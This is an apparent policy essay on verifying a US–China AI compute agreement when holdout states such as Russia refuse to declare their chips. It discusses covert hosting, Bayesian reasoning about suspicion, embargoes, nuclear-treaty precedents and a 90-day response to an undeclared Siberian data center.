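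Scher and colleagues warn that if the United States and China stopped without enforcing the halt globally, the next closest developer would overtake them, likely in a couple of years. Judging by hardware alone, that developer is unlikely to be Russian. About 72% of AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, according to Epoch AI's analysis of customs and production data. Out of a total of 20 million, the remaining 18% would be 3.6 million, or 360 times the central guess for Russia. Plan A's allowance covers only a twelfth of that remainder. Negotiators who wanted to close most of the gap would therefore spend their first year on Europe, the Gulf and Southeast Asia, and turn to Russia later.

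Comparing Russia's stock with training runs may understate the risk it poses, because a holdout can use a model it didn't train. The Russia Program describes Russian companies already building products on open Chinese models. If someone stole or leaked a much stronger model, Russia's chips would determine how many copies it could run. Newer chips are particularly good at running models. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li compares the 4.6-fold growth in capacity to run AI agents with 2.6-fold growth in plain computing power. An average H100-equivalent could therefore run about 1.8 times as many agents as a year earlier, and a register of H100-equivalents alone would miss the difference. The MIRI draft concentrates on training, and Scher and colleagues say that controlling the use of finished models would take more invasive measures.

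### Hosting chips for a signatory

A country can host far more chips than it owns. A Chinese company that wanted to train a model above an agreed limit could ship 100,000 H100-equivalents to a new data center in Siberia, operate them over the internet and bring the finished model home on a few disks. In 90 days those chips could perform 3.1 × 10^26 operations, ten times as many as Russia's own chips could. Inspectors in China would still find every declared site in order. An American company could do the same in a country friendly to the United States. There is no public evidence that either has happened.

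Builders have installed chips at this speed before. Colossus 1 in Memphis grew from 100,000 to 200,000 H100-equivalents between September 2024 and February 2025, according to Epoch AI. The site added ten times the estimated Russian total in under six months, though its owner was unusually quick. A lack of electricity need not prevent such a project in Russia. At 1.2 kilowatts each, 100,000 H100s would need 120 megawatts, less than 5% of the power that Russian data centers had in 2024.

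Getting the chips would be harder. If a signatory had already registered them by serial number, inspectors would notice at their next visit that the chips were gone. A cheater would be safer using chips that were never registered. A quarter of the smuggled chips in China would be 165,000 H100-equivalents, based on Epoch AI's median estimate. New Huawei chips would also work if Beijing kept inspectors out of the factories. Huawei's data center at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has about 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2 by Epoch AI's estimate, or roughly 77,000 H100-equivalents. Adding a data center of that size in Russia would make the compute there nearly nine times as large.

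Renting would be simpler, because the signatory would not have to move any of its own chips. The tenant could use only the chips the Russian owner had, but it could pay the owner to buy more. Public ownership data would not reveal either arrangement, because Epoch AI's figures don't show who rents the chips or which country they are in.

A signatory would risk the host seizing the chips or copying the model, though, and in Russia a drone might destroy the building. A government that wanted to cheat might trust its own intelligence service to run a hidden site more than it trusted Russia to host one. Hosting is most attractive for a project too big to hide at home, so analysts should watch for new substations and construction in the host country. They would learn little about how many chips the country could take from counting those already there.

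### Suspicion between the signatories

Scher and colleagues expect that, from the first day, China and the United States will each assume the other is hiding chips. An unexplained data center in a third country would add to this distrust.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability when new evidence arrives, gives a way to calculate how much a discovery should add to the suspicion. In terms of odds,

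new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the chance of seeing the evidence if the partner is cheating, divided by the chance of seeing it if the partner is honest. Suppose Washington thinks there is a 10% chance that Beijing is cheating, or odds of 1 to 9. It then finds a hall full of unexplained chips in Russia. If such a discovery is three times as likely when Beijing is cheating as when it is honest, the odds become 3 to 9, and the chance rises to 25%.

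The ratio of 3 is only an illustration, because nobody has measured the real one. It could come from a 60% chance of finding unexplained chips in a given year if Beijing is cheating and a 20% chance if it is honest. The 20% is high because Russia buys chips through middlemen and declares none of them, so unexplained chips would turn up in Russia even if China kept every promise.

If Russia then declared the hall, and the serial numbers led to a middleman in India and a Russian bank, Washington would have been about as likely to find the hall whether or not Beijing was cheating. The ratio would fall to 1, and the chance that Beijing was cheating would return to 10%. If the serial numbers led to a Chinese cloud company instead, the ratio would rise well above 3.

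If Russia instead declares its own chips before any discovery, that rules out most of the innocent explanations for a later find. In the table, a full declaration cuts the chance of unexplained chips when the partner is honest from 20% to 5%. The last row covers the case where Russia also helps a cheating partner by listing Chinese chips as Russian.

| What the host does | Chance of unexplained chips if the partner cheats | Chance if the partner is honest | Ratio | Suspicion after a find | Suspicion if nothing turns up |
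|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declares nothing | 60% | 20% | 3 | 25% | 5% |
| Declares fully and honestly | 60% | 5% | 12 | 57% | 4% |
| Declares but covers for the partner | 15% | 5% | 3 | 25% | 9% |

An honest declaration from Russia makes false alarms much rarer, so Washington's suspicion after a find rises to 57%, from 25% without the declaration. If the chance of a false alarm is 20% each year, an honest partner has only a one-in-three chance of getting through five years without one. Cutting the annual chance to 5% raises that to better than three in four. If Russia is covering for Beijing, however, the declaration makes Washington less likely to find the cheating, and finding nothing barely lowers its suspicion. Washington should therefore want the serial numbers checked against factory records before it relies on the declaration.

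The starting suspicion matters as much as the ratio. A government that began at 40% would reach 67% after the same discovery. Two independent discoveries, each with a ratio of 3, would raise a government's suspicion from 10% to 50%, and it might well leave the agreement at that point. But two halls supplied by the same smuggling ring are closer to one piece of evidence, and officials under pressure could easily count them as two.

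### How much undeclared compute is tolerable

People who accept a small gap compare the hidden chips with the declared ones. A co-author of Plan A did this for a covert project with about 100,000 GPUs. If the declared companies used even a tenth of their 19.7 million H100-equivalents for frontier research, they would have about 20 times as much compute as the covert project. With training compute growing fivefold a year, the project would have as much compute as the leaders had almost two years earlier.

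Hidden chips also add fairly little to what a signatory could do by simply walking out, though they would give a cheater time to work before anyone reacts. China's 10% share of a stock of 20 million H100-equivalents is 2 million, nearly seven times the whole 1.5% gap, and Beijing would still control those chips when it left. Scher and colleagues concede that leaving existing chips in place could let a country that flouted their agreement move quickly. They estimate that rebuilding might take a decade or more if the world scrapped its chips and factories.

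The opposing argument is that the number of chips needed for a dangerous system keeps falling. At the threefold annual improvement that Scher and colleagues cite, 10,000 chips would do the work of 270,000 of today's after three years, so Russia's present stock could then do nearly as much as all the chips in the 1.5% gap can do today. Improvement can also come in jumps. They also cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone cut the computing needed by a factor of 7.2. If a covert project a twentieth the size of its rivals made one such discovery and kept it secret, it would make up most of the difference.

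Limits on research make this worse if covert developers ignore them. In the discussion of the AI Futures Project's plan, one commenter noted that progress in the AI 2040 scenario comes mostly from more computing power, because the deal deliberately holds back better algorithms. An easy algorithmic breakthrough would therefore matter more there than in a world that slowed the supply of chips and let research continue. A covert team could pursue the ideas that declared companies had to leave alone. It could also read those companies' own ideas, which Plan A, as quoted by another commenter, requires to be "totally transparent to the public".

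Such a team's speed is less clear. A secret group in one country would probably progress more slowly than the threefold rate, which describes a worldwide field with thousands of researchers and huge budgets for experiments. If the commenter who attributed about 90% of algorithmic progress to scale is right, a team with few chips would find few improvements. Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for the research they want to restrict, which would make it easier to notice if some disappeared into a secret program. But a holdout that had signed nothing could employ such people openly.

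In another reply to Plan A, a commenter pointed out that the most likely covert projects are the signatories' own. The US and Chinese governments could probably assemble more hidden compute and knowledge than any outsider. If both learned of an algorithm efficient enough to run superintelligence on modest hardware, each could run it without the other knowing. The deal would then survive only if both governments feared the technology so much that neither would use it, even knowing that the other could. The commenter considered this possible but "a significantly higher bar" than the concern needed to sign the deal.

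The two sides would also measure a gap differently. The share of chips that are undeclared is a sensible measure if the danger is falling behind a hidden rival, because a covert project that can't buy more chips matters less as the declared stock grows. If the danger is that someone builds a particular system at all, only the absolute number of undeclared chips matters. With the stock growing 2.6-fold a year, an undeclared share that stayed at 1.5% would grow from 300,000 to about 2 million H100-equivalents in two years.

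One participant in the same discussion prefers a variant called "Plan A*", which would heavily restrict the supply of chips but let algorithms improve, and guesses that it could gain 15 to 30 years by itself. Undeclared compute would be a bigger problem under this variant than under Plan A. The declared stock would hardly grow, so 300,000 hidden chips would remain about 1.5% of the total, and better algorithms would make each of them more useful every year.

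For a first agreement that lets development continue, a 1.5% gap seems tolerable if the missing chips are scattered among many owners, but much less tolerable if one state could control 300,000 of them. A percentage limit would not distinguish these cases, so the parties could instead limit the number of undeclared chips that any one government might control. They could start somewhere below 100,000 H100-equivalents and lower the limit as training methods improve. Russia's estimated stock would be below that limit for now, but a hosted Chinese or American cluster might not be.

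## Responding to an owner that refuses

If a company in Johor refuses to declare its chips but Malaysia wants the declaration, Malaysian officials can withdraw the site's permit or cut off its power. If the host state supports the refusal, as Russia probably would, the signatories have six main responses, which the table lists roughly from mildest to most severe.

| Response | Who decides | Evidence needed | How it could fail |
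|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the signatory with influence to act | That signatory | A named owner or supplier | It doesn't press hard |
| Buy the holdout in | Both signatories, and Congress if sanctions change | A rough count, to set the price | Other states refuse until they are paid too |
| Cut off its chip supply | Both signatories together | The refusal itself | Smuggling, and chips already installed |
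| Bar signatories' firms from hosting there | Each signatory, for its own firms | The refusal itself | Front companies |
| Watch from outside and keep a lead | Each signatory separately | Regular intelligence | A stolen model or an unseen breakthrough |
| Sabotage or force | The attacking government | Strong signs of a dangerous project | Retaliation |

Watching an owner that refuses to declare its compute does the owner no harm. This response comes fifth because it means giving up on a declaration, which the signatories should do only after trying the first four.

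### Asking and paying

A request to the signatory with influence works best when it names an owner and a supplier. Beijing can easily answer a general request about "Russian compute" by reporting that it has raised the matter with Moscow, but it would find it harder to be vague about 2,000 servers that a named Chinese factory sold to a named Russian bank.

China's dealings with North Korea suggest that such pressure can bring about talks but may not secure compliance. In early 2003 Beijing reportedly shut an oil pipeline to North Korea for three days, and within weeks North Korean officials came to Beijing for talks with the Americans. The talks continued on and off for years, but North Korea tested a nuclear bomb in October 2006.

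The signatories could pay a holdout in chips, but MIRI, in a post on states outside its draft agreement, suggests giving such states access to the signatories' own computing clusters. Unlike shipped chips, that access can be ended if the holdout breaks its word. At $2 per GPU-hour, a year's use of 10,000 H100s, about as much compute as Russia is likely to have, would cost about $175 million, which is cheap for a declaration. But Russian users would have to work on machines that Washington or Beijing could monitor, and Putin has already called dependence on foreign AI unacceptable.

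Paying one holdout also encourages others to refuse. If twenty states asked for the same access, it would cost $3.5 billion a year, and states that had declared without payment would want access too. The signatories could avoid encouraging refusals by offering the same terms to every state that declares, so that none gains by waiting.

Security assurances cost less than compute, but they have a poor record. In 1994 Ukraine agreed to give up the Soviet nuclear warheads on its territory, and Russia, the United States and Britain promised to respect its borders. Russia seized Crimea twenty years later and launched a full-scale invasion in 2022. A state with this history in mind will want something it can keep instead of a promise.

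### Cutting off chips and hosting

The US and China have to impose any chip embargo jointly, because a buyer that Nvidia turns away can go to Huawei, and vice versa. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a "Secure Chips Agreement" that would make restrictions automatic. A state could import advanced chips only if an international agency had certified that state's regulation of frontier AI. This would suit Beijing better than an embargo aimed only at Russia, because Chinese officials would not have to single out a friend.

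MIRI expects a holdout's stock to shrink under an embargo as chips break and become obsolete, but better training methods could more than make up for the losses. Suppose a fifth of the original chips fail each year, while the computing needed for a given capability falls by two-thirds each year. The surviving chips could do 2.4 times as much as the original stock after one year (0.8 × 3) and 5.4 times as much after two (0.6 × 9). This assumes that research continues elsewhere and that the holdout can read it. An embargo would not make the holdout's existing chips harmless, though it would leave the holdout further behind rivals that keep buying chips.

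Washington and Beijing are competing to win over third countries. According to Outlook Business, the US State Department has drafted a letter to 35 countries that signed an American statement on AI. The letter warns that they could lose their place in the US-led coalition if they also join China's. About two dozen countries have joined Pax Silica, Washington's initiative on AI supply chains, according to GDN Online. As long as this competition lasts, a state under pressure from one side can ask the other for chips.

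A hosting ban is easier, because each signatory would only have to stop its own companies from owning, operating or renting chips in the holdout state. The MIRI draft agreement has a related rule against helping with banned AI research anywhere, whether by funding it, hosting it, teaching it or supplying chips. The rule is meant to cover individuals as well as firms, so a Chinese engineer in Shenzhen who ran a forbidden training project in Siberia would be breaking the rules in China.

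The signatories should make a hosting ban automatic from the first day of an agreement. The ban requires little of them and addresses the risk that a holdout's data center is secretly serving one of them. Front companies could evade it, as investigators' trouble finding Megaspeed's owner suggests. It would also be useless if the secret tenant were a signatory's own government.

### Watching from outside

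If the holdout keeps its chips and refuses to declare them, the signatories can estimate how many it has and keep their own declared developers well ahead. Suppose they want 20 times a holdout's compute for frontier work. They would need 200,000 H100-equivalents to exceed Russia's estimated 10,000 by that margin, and Colossus 2 alone has more than five times that number. If the holdout were a hosted cluster of 100,000, they would need 2 million.

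This response would work much better under Plan A than under a halt, because signatories that halted would keep only the lead they had when they stopped. Even under Plan A, each signatory would have a reason to keep building, and the other might suspect it of using the holdout as an excuse.

Officials who only monitor a holdout can also keep finding reasons to wait. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, suggested that supporters and critics of a slowdown agree in advance on the events that would justify one. Mowshowitz, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, welcomed the idea in theory but doubted that anyone would keep such a promise, because people have crossed many supposed red lines in AI. Washington and Beijing could still try it on holdouts, using a numerical threshold because it is harder to dispute than a word like "dangerous". For example,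 they could agree that any new undeclared site with more than 50,000 chips would trigger a joint embargo.

### What the MIRI draft provides

Under Article I of the draft, only parties may own or operate AI chips that could lead to superintelligence if unsupervised. A state that does not join therefore loses access to new chips, even if it has done nothing suspicious. Article X encourages parties to help look for dangerous projects in non-party states but does not require them to.

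A party that suspects another of a violation can demand an explanation. The other party has 36 hours to acknowledge the request and five days to answer it. If the answer doesn't satisfy the accuser, the Executive Council can order a challenge inspection, and the host must admit inspectors within 24 hours. The council can order up to 20 of these inspections a year in any one party's territory. If it finds a violation, it can require extra monitoring, make the offender give up hardware or call for sanctions. Either the United States or China could veto an inspection to protect itself or a friendly state. A state that never signed has no duty to admit inspectors.

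Article XII covers the most severe responses, which the draft calls Protective Actions. Any party may take them if there is credible evidence that a state or other actor, inside or outside the agreement, is developing superintelligence or is about to. They include cyberattacks, seizing chips and military strikes on AI hardware. Scher and colleagues intend them as a last resort. Except in emergencies, trade sanctions, asset freezes, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council should come first. The attacker must name its targets publicly and state what would make it stop. It must not use the attack to take territory or change a government.

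This article requires evidence of work aimed at superintelligence to justify an attack, so refusing to declare is not enough. But under the draft's definitions, anyone whose unauthorized AI development breaks the training limits is presumed to have that aim. The presumption would cover a holdout that trained a model with a little over 10^24 operations, which is a low threshold for an airstrike, since DeepSeek-R1 took about four times as many.

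A single government can decide on its own to attack. The council reviews the action afterwards, but the United States and China could each apparently block a finding against itself. Other parties promise not to treat a proper Protective Action as a provocation, but Russia, as an outsider, would have made no such promise.

Scher and colleagues cite past uses of force and sabotage as precedents, including the American and British bombing of Iraq in 1998, the Stuxnet computer worm that wrecked Iranian centrifuges, and the June 2025 strikes on Iran. None of the target countries had nuclear weapons. Even a cyberattack on Russia that could not be traced with certainty would be too risky to justify over 10,000 H100-equivalents.

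### Whether the rest of the world would join

Plan A needs far fewer of these responses because it expects most countries to join willingly. According to Dave Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, the plan asserts that worldwide participation would be "surprisingly easy". *Executive summary*, an unofficial digest of the plan by hardlyworking1, explains that the plan expects the United States to keep its lead in AI, which would make other countries eager for a deal that shared the benefits.

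Friedman replies that third states would bargain for themselves. Taiwan, South Korea, Japan, the Netherlands and the European Union have their own interests, as do cloud providers and the governments that host data centers. They would ask for access to technology, exemptions, security guarantees and a share of the profits. Each could delay the deal, because the signatories need its factories, machines or buildings.

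Friedman's objection is most convincing for countries in the chip supply chain. A country that makes no chips and wants to buy them has much less to bargain with, and Plan A may be right that it would join quickly. Russia falls between the two. It supplies nothing that the chip industry can't get elsewhere, but it has a nuclear arsenal and a Security Council veto, and it may not care much about sharing in someone else's AI economy.

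Plan A also asks Canada to host new Chinese data centers and Mongolia to host new American ones, placing each government's data centers where its rival could most easily reach them. Both hosts would receive money, jobs and a share of the new AI economy. Friedman objects that this treats sovereign countries as convenient locations. Kyle Corbitt, whom Mowshowitz quotes, could not imagine Canadian voters accepting thousands of Chinese data centers, especially if the reason was that Canada made a soft target. Mowshowitz thinks getting agreement would not be an especially hard part of the plan if the economics worked. Even if he is right, Canada could demand a great deal in return once the whole arrangement depended on it.

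### Disputes between the signatories

These locations are meant to create what Plan A calls "mutually assured compute destruction". If the deal collapsed, China would move to seize the American data centers in Mongolia, and the United States would destroy its own chips there to keep them out of Chinese hands. The same would happen to China's chips in Canada, with the roles reversed. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* describes another version that relies on kill switches controlled by the rival. Each government would then know that it would lose most of its new compute if it broke the deal.

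This threat puts no pressure on a holdout that has placed no chips within anyone else's reach. An undeclared site in Russia could trigger the mechanism only between the United States and China, and only if one accused the other of being behind the site.

Plan A has no procedure for settling such an accusation. This is the blogger 1a3orn's main objection in *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, which uses an example from the plan. In 2031 a Chinese company finds a promising way for AI systems to keep learning on the job. American regulators want it banned, Chinese regulators don't, and the two presidents bargain, threaten and shout at each other until they agree. 1a3orn argues that agreements are supposed to narrow what the parties can fight about, as the World Trade Organization's dispute system does, and that governments won't put their economies at a rival's mercy without first knowing how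 they would settle disputes. 1a3orn also doubts that the gap is an oversight, because a procedure that suited Washington would tend not to suit Beijing.

Replying for the AI Futures Project, one of Plan A's authors said the team had debated how much structure to impose and thought it had chosen well, but would adopt a better arrangement if anyone proposed one. The author argued that open research and the threat to compute would improve on the present situation even if governments had to improvise case by case. 1a3orn replied that a government could also use the threat for unrelated reasons. For example, if China's economy came to depend less on AI chips than America's, Beijing might gain by destroying both sides' compute. 1a3orn added that nuclear deterrence has radar to detect a launch, while a dangerous AI project might be visible only to experts who disagree.

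The author's answer reasonably defends Plan A as better than no deal, but it doesn't help an official in Beijing who has five days to explain a data center in Siberia. The MIRI draft at least gives that official a deadline and a procedure.

In Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, Tom Davidson doubts that governments would carry out the threat to destroy data centers. He points out that the fear of retaliation that deters nuclear strikes would also discourage China from destroying American data centers, since it would lose its own. The victim of cheating would have to choose between certain economic disaster and a race it might still win. Davidson suggests letting highly reliable AI systems bomb the data centers without human approval, but this would be very hard to reconcile with Trump and Xi's reported agreement on keeping humans in military decisions.

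Friedman reports that Plan A puts the chance of its deal collapsing or becoming seriously impaired within ten years at roughly 48%. If the risk were the same every year, that would be about 6% a year, or 28% over the first five years. Individual authors give the plan only a 3 to 15% chance of happening.

A holdout that reveals the locations of its data centers can't take the information back if the deal fails. Russia might reasonably refuse to reveal its sites to join an arrangement with only about even odds of lasting ten years. The signatories could make disclosure easier to accept by asking first for facts that go out of date, such as the number of chips, and leaving exact locations until later.

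### Nuclear precedents

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, is the closest precedent for getting almost every country to accept limits on a dangerous technology. It has 191 parties, but they took a long time to join. China and France stayed out until 1992. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and all three acquired nuclear weapons, though Israel has never confirmed having them.

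India's case shows how a holdout can gain by waiting. After it tested a nuclear bomb in 1974, supplier countries restricted nuclear sales to it for more than three decades. In 2008 they lifted most of the restrictions at Washington's urging, and India opened its civilian reactors to international inspectors while keeping its military ones closed. The deal gave inspectors more access, but Pakistan promptly asked for the same deal, and China kept building reactors in Pakistan without one. A similar deal on chips might add Russia's commercial data centers to a register but leave out its military ones. The signatories would have to decide beforehand whether a partial declaration justified concessions.

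North Korea joined the NPT in 1985. It announced its withdrawal in 1993 but suspended it one day before the required three months' notice ran out. When it announced its withdrawal again in January 2003, it argued that only one day of notice remained. It kept its reactor and plutonium after leaving. The Security Council imposed sanctions after its 2006 nuclear test, but they did not make North Korea disarm.

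Scher and colleagues try to prevent states from escaping their agreement by withdrawing. A state that leaves must give 12 months' notice and, during that year, hand over or disable its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment. It can still be subject to Protective Actions after it leaves. Scher and colleagues concede that barriers to leaving are hard to maintain in practice, and a government determined to leave could keep its chips. They mention kill switches as an option because these would work without that government's cooperation, but leave them out of the draft.

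One country can easily stop the monitoring of another. In March 2024, Russia vetoed the renewal of the UN panel of experts that had reported on violations of the North Korea sanctions since 2009. China abstained, and the other 13 members of the Security Council voted to keep the panel. The sanctions remained in force, but the panel closed at the end of April. According to the United States and South Korea, Russia was by then buying North Korean weapons for its war in Ukraine. Such purchases would have violated the sanctions. Eleven countries later set up their own monitoring team, without Russia, China or UN authority.

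A chip register shouldn't depend on regular votes to continue. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran had a better rule, under which UN sanctions would return after a complaint unless the Security Council voted to stop them. A veto therefore couldn't block the sanctions, and they returned in September 2025. But Russia and China refused to recognize them, so the rule settled the legal question without getting the two countries to enforce the sanctions. A US–China arrangement could similarly have a monitoring body that continues its work unless both governments vote to close it.

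The nuclear analogy is most accurate about politics. A holdout with a powerful ally can survive sanctions, and the ally's priorities can change. Chips and bombs differ as hardware, and only some of those differences help the signatories.

The signatories have an advantage in controlling supply. North Korea could mine its own uranium and run its own reactor, but it can't make an advanced AI chip. MIRI notes that even TSMC depends on a single Dutch company, ASML, for the machines that print the finest circuits. China is working to replace both suppliers, which is another reason an embargo needs its cooperation. Chips also wear out within years and must be replaced, whereas plutonium-239 has a half-life of 24,000 years.

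Training runs are harder to detect than nuclear tests. Seismometers in many countries picked up North Korea's first nuclear test, but a training run produces no seismic signal. A stolen model, unlike a stolen bomb, can also be copied to any data center with enough chips. The two technologies differ most in how many failures the world can tolerate. The NPT is widely considered a success although four states outside it have nuclear weapons. Scher and colleagues consider a single superintelligence as dangerous as a mass nuclear exchange, so by their standard an AI agreement with the NPT's record would have failed.

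### Fifty thousand chips in Russia

Suppose a US–China register has been running for a year under an agreement that lets AI development continue. American satellites find a new, undeclared data center in Siberia with a large substation, and an informer reports that it holds 50,000 AI chips in Chinese-made servers.

The servers' origin doesn't show who owns or uses them. They could contain Huawei or Nvidia chips. Moscow State University, for example, bought Nvidia chips through a Chinese company. The user could be a Russian bank, the Russian army or a Chinese developer avoiding limits at home. If each chip runs at 50% to 100% of an H100's speed, the site has 25,000 to 50,000 H100-equivalents, several times the central estimate of Russia's total compute today.

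At the training speed assumed earlier, the site would pass the MIRI draft's limit of 10^24 operations in 14 to 28 hours. Under that draft, evidence of such a run would allow Protective Actions almost at once. But the site would need 9.5 to 19 months to match the computing used for Grok 4. Under an agreement that allows development, the two governments would therefore have time to spend 90 days identifying the site's owner.

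| Days | What Washington could ask of Beijing | What Beijing could ask of Washington |
|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | Whether any Chinese company supplied, runs or rents the site | The images, and a promise not to pass Beijing's answers to Ukraine |
| 6–30 | Factory records for the servers, and a pause in deliveries of parts | Serial numbers of any Nvidia chips inside, and no new sanctions on the suppliers for now |
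| 31–60 | Pressure on Moscow to name the owner, the main user and the number of chips | An offer for Moscow, such as remote computing time, and no demand for floor plans |
| 61–90 | Removal of any Chinese tenant and a cap on future deliveries | The same treatment for an unexplained site in a country friendly to the United States |

Whether Beijing answers at all may depend on its request about Ukraine. If a drone hit the building a week after Chinese officials had described it to the Americans, Moscow would blame Beijing, and Beijing would not answer another such question.

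Washington should begin with requests that an honest Beijing could easily meet, because failure to meet a difficult request reveals little. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that the discovery has raised Washington's estimate of the probability of Chinese cheating to 25%. Getting Moscow to declare is hard. If Beijing would fail 90% of the time if it were cheating and 70% of the time if it were honest, failure raises the estimate only to 30%. Factory records are much easier to supply. If Beijing would withhold them 80% of the time if it were cheating and 20% of the time if it were honest, withholding them raises the estimate to 57%, and supplying them lowers it to about 8%. These percentages are invented. A cheating government could also forge the records, so Washington would want to check them against its own intelligence.

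If the records lead to a Russian buyer and nothing points to a Chinese tenant, the signatories should add the site to their estimate for Russia, enforce the hosting ban and keep monitoring the site. Beijing could make further deliveries conditional on a declaration, since the site will need spare parts. If a Chinese company is the tenant, Beijing should order it out and tell Washington what it trained there. The tenancy would not prove that the Chinese government knew, and a quick, full answer from Beijing would be some evidence that it didn't.

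If Beijing has supplied no records by day 90, Washington would have better options than leaving the agreement or attacking a building in a nuclear-armed country. It could treat the site as Chinese and ask Beijing to switch off 50,000 H100-equivalents of declared compute until the records arrive. That would be about 2.5% of China's stock if China has 2 million, and at $2 per GPU-hour it would cost Chinese companies about $216 million every 90 days. Beijing could end this cost at any time by opening a factory's sales ledger. If Beijing refused to switch anything off, Washington could withhold chip licenses of similar value until the records arrived.
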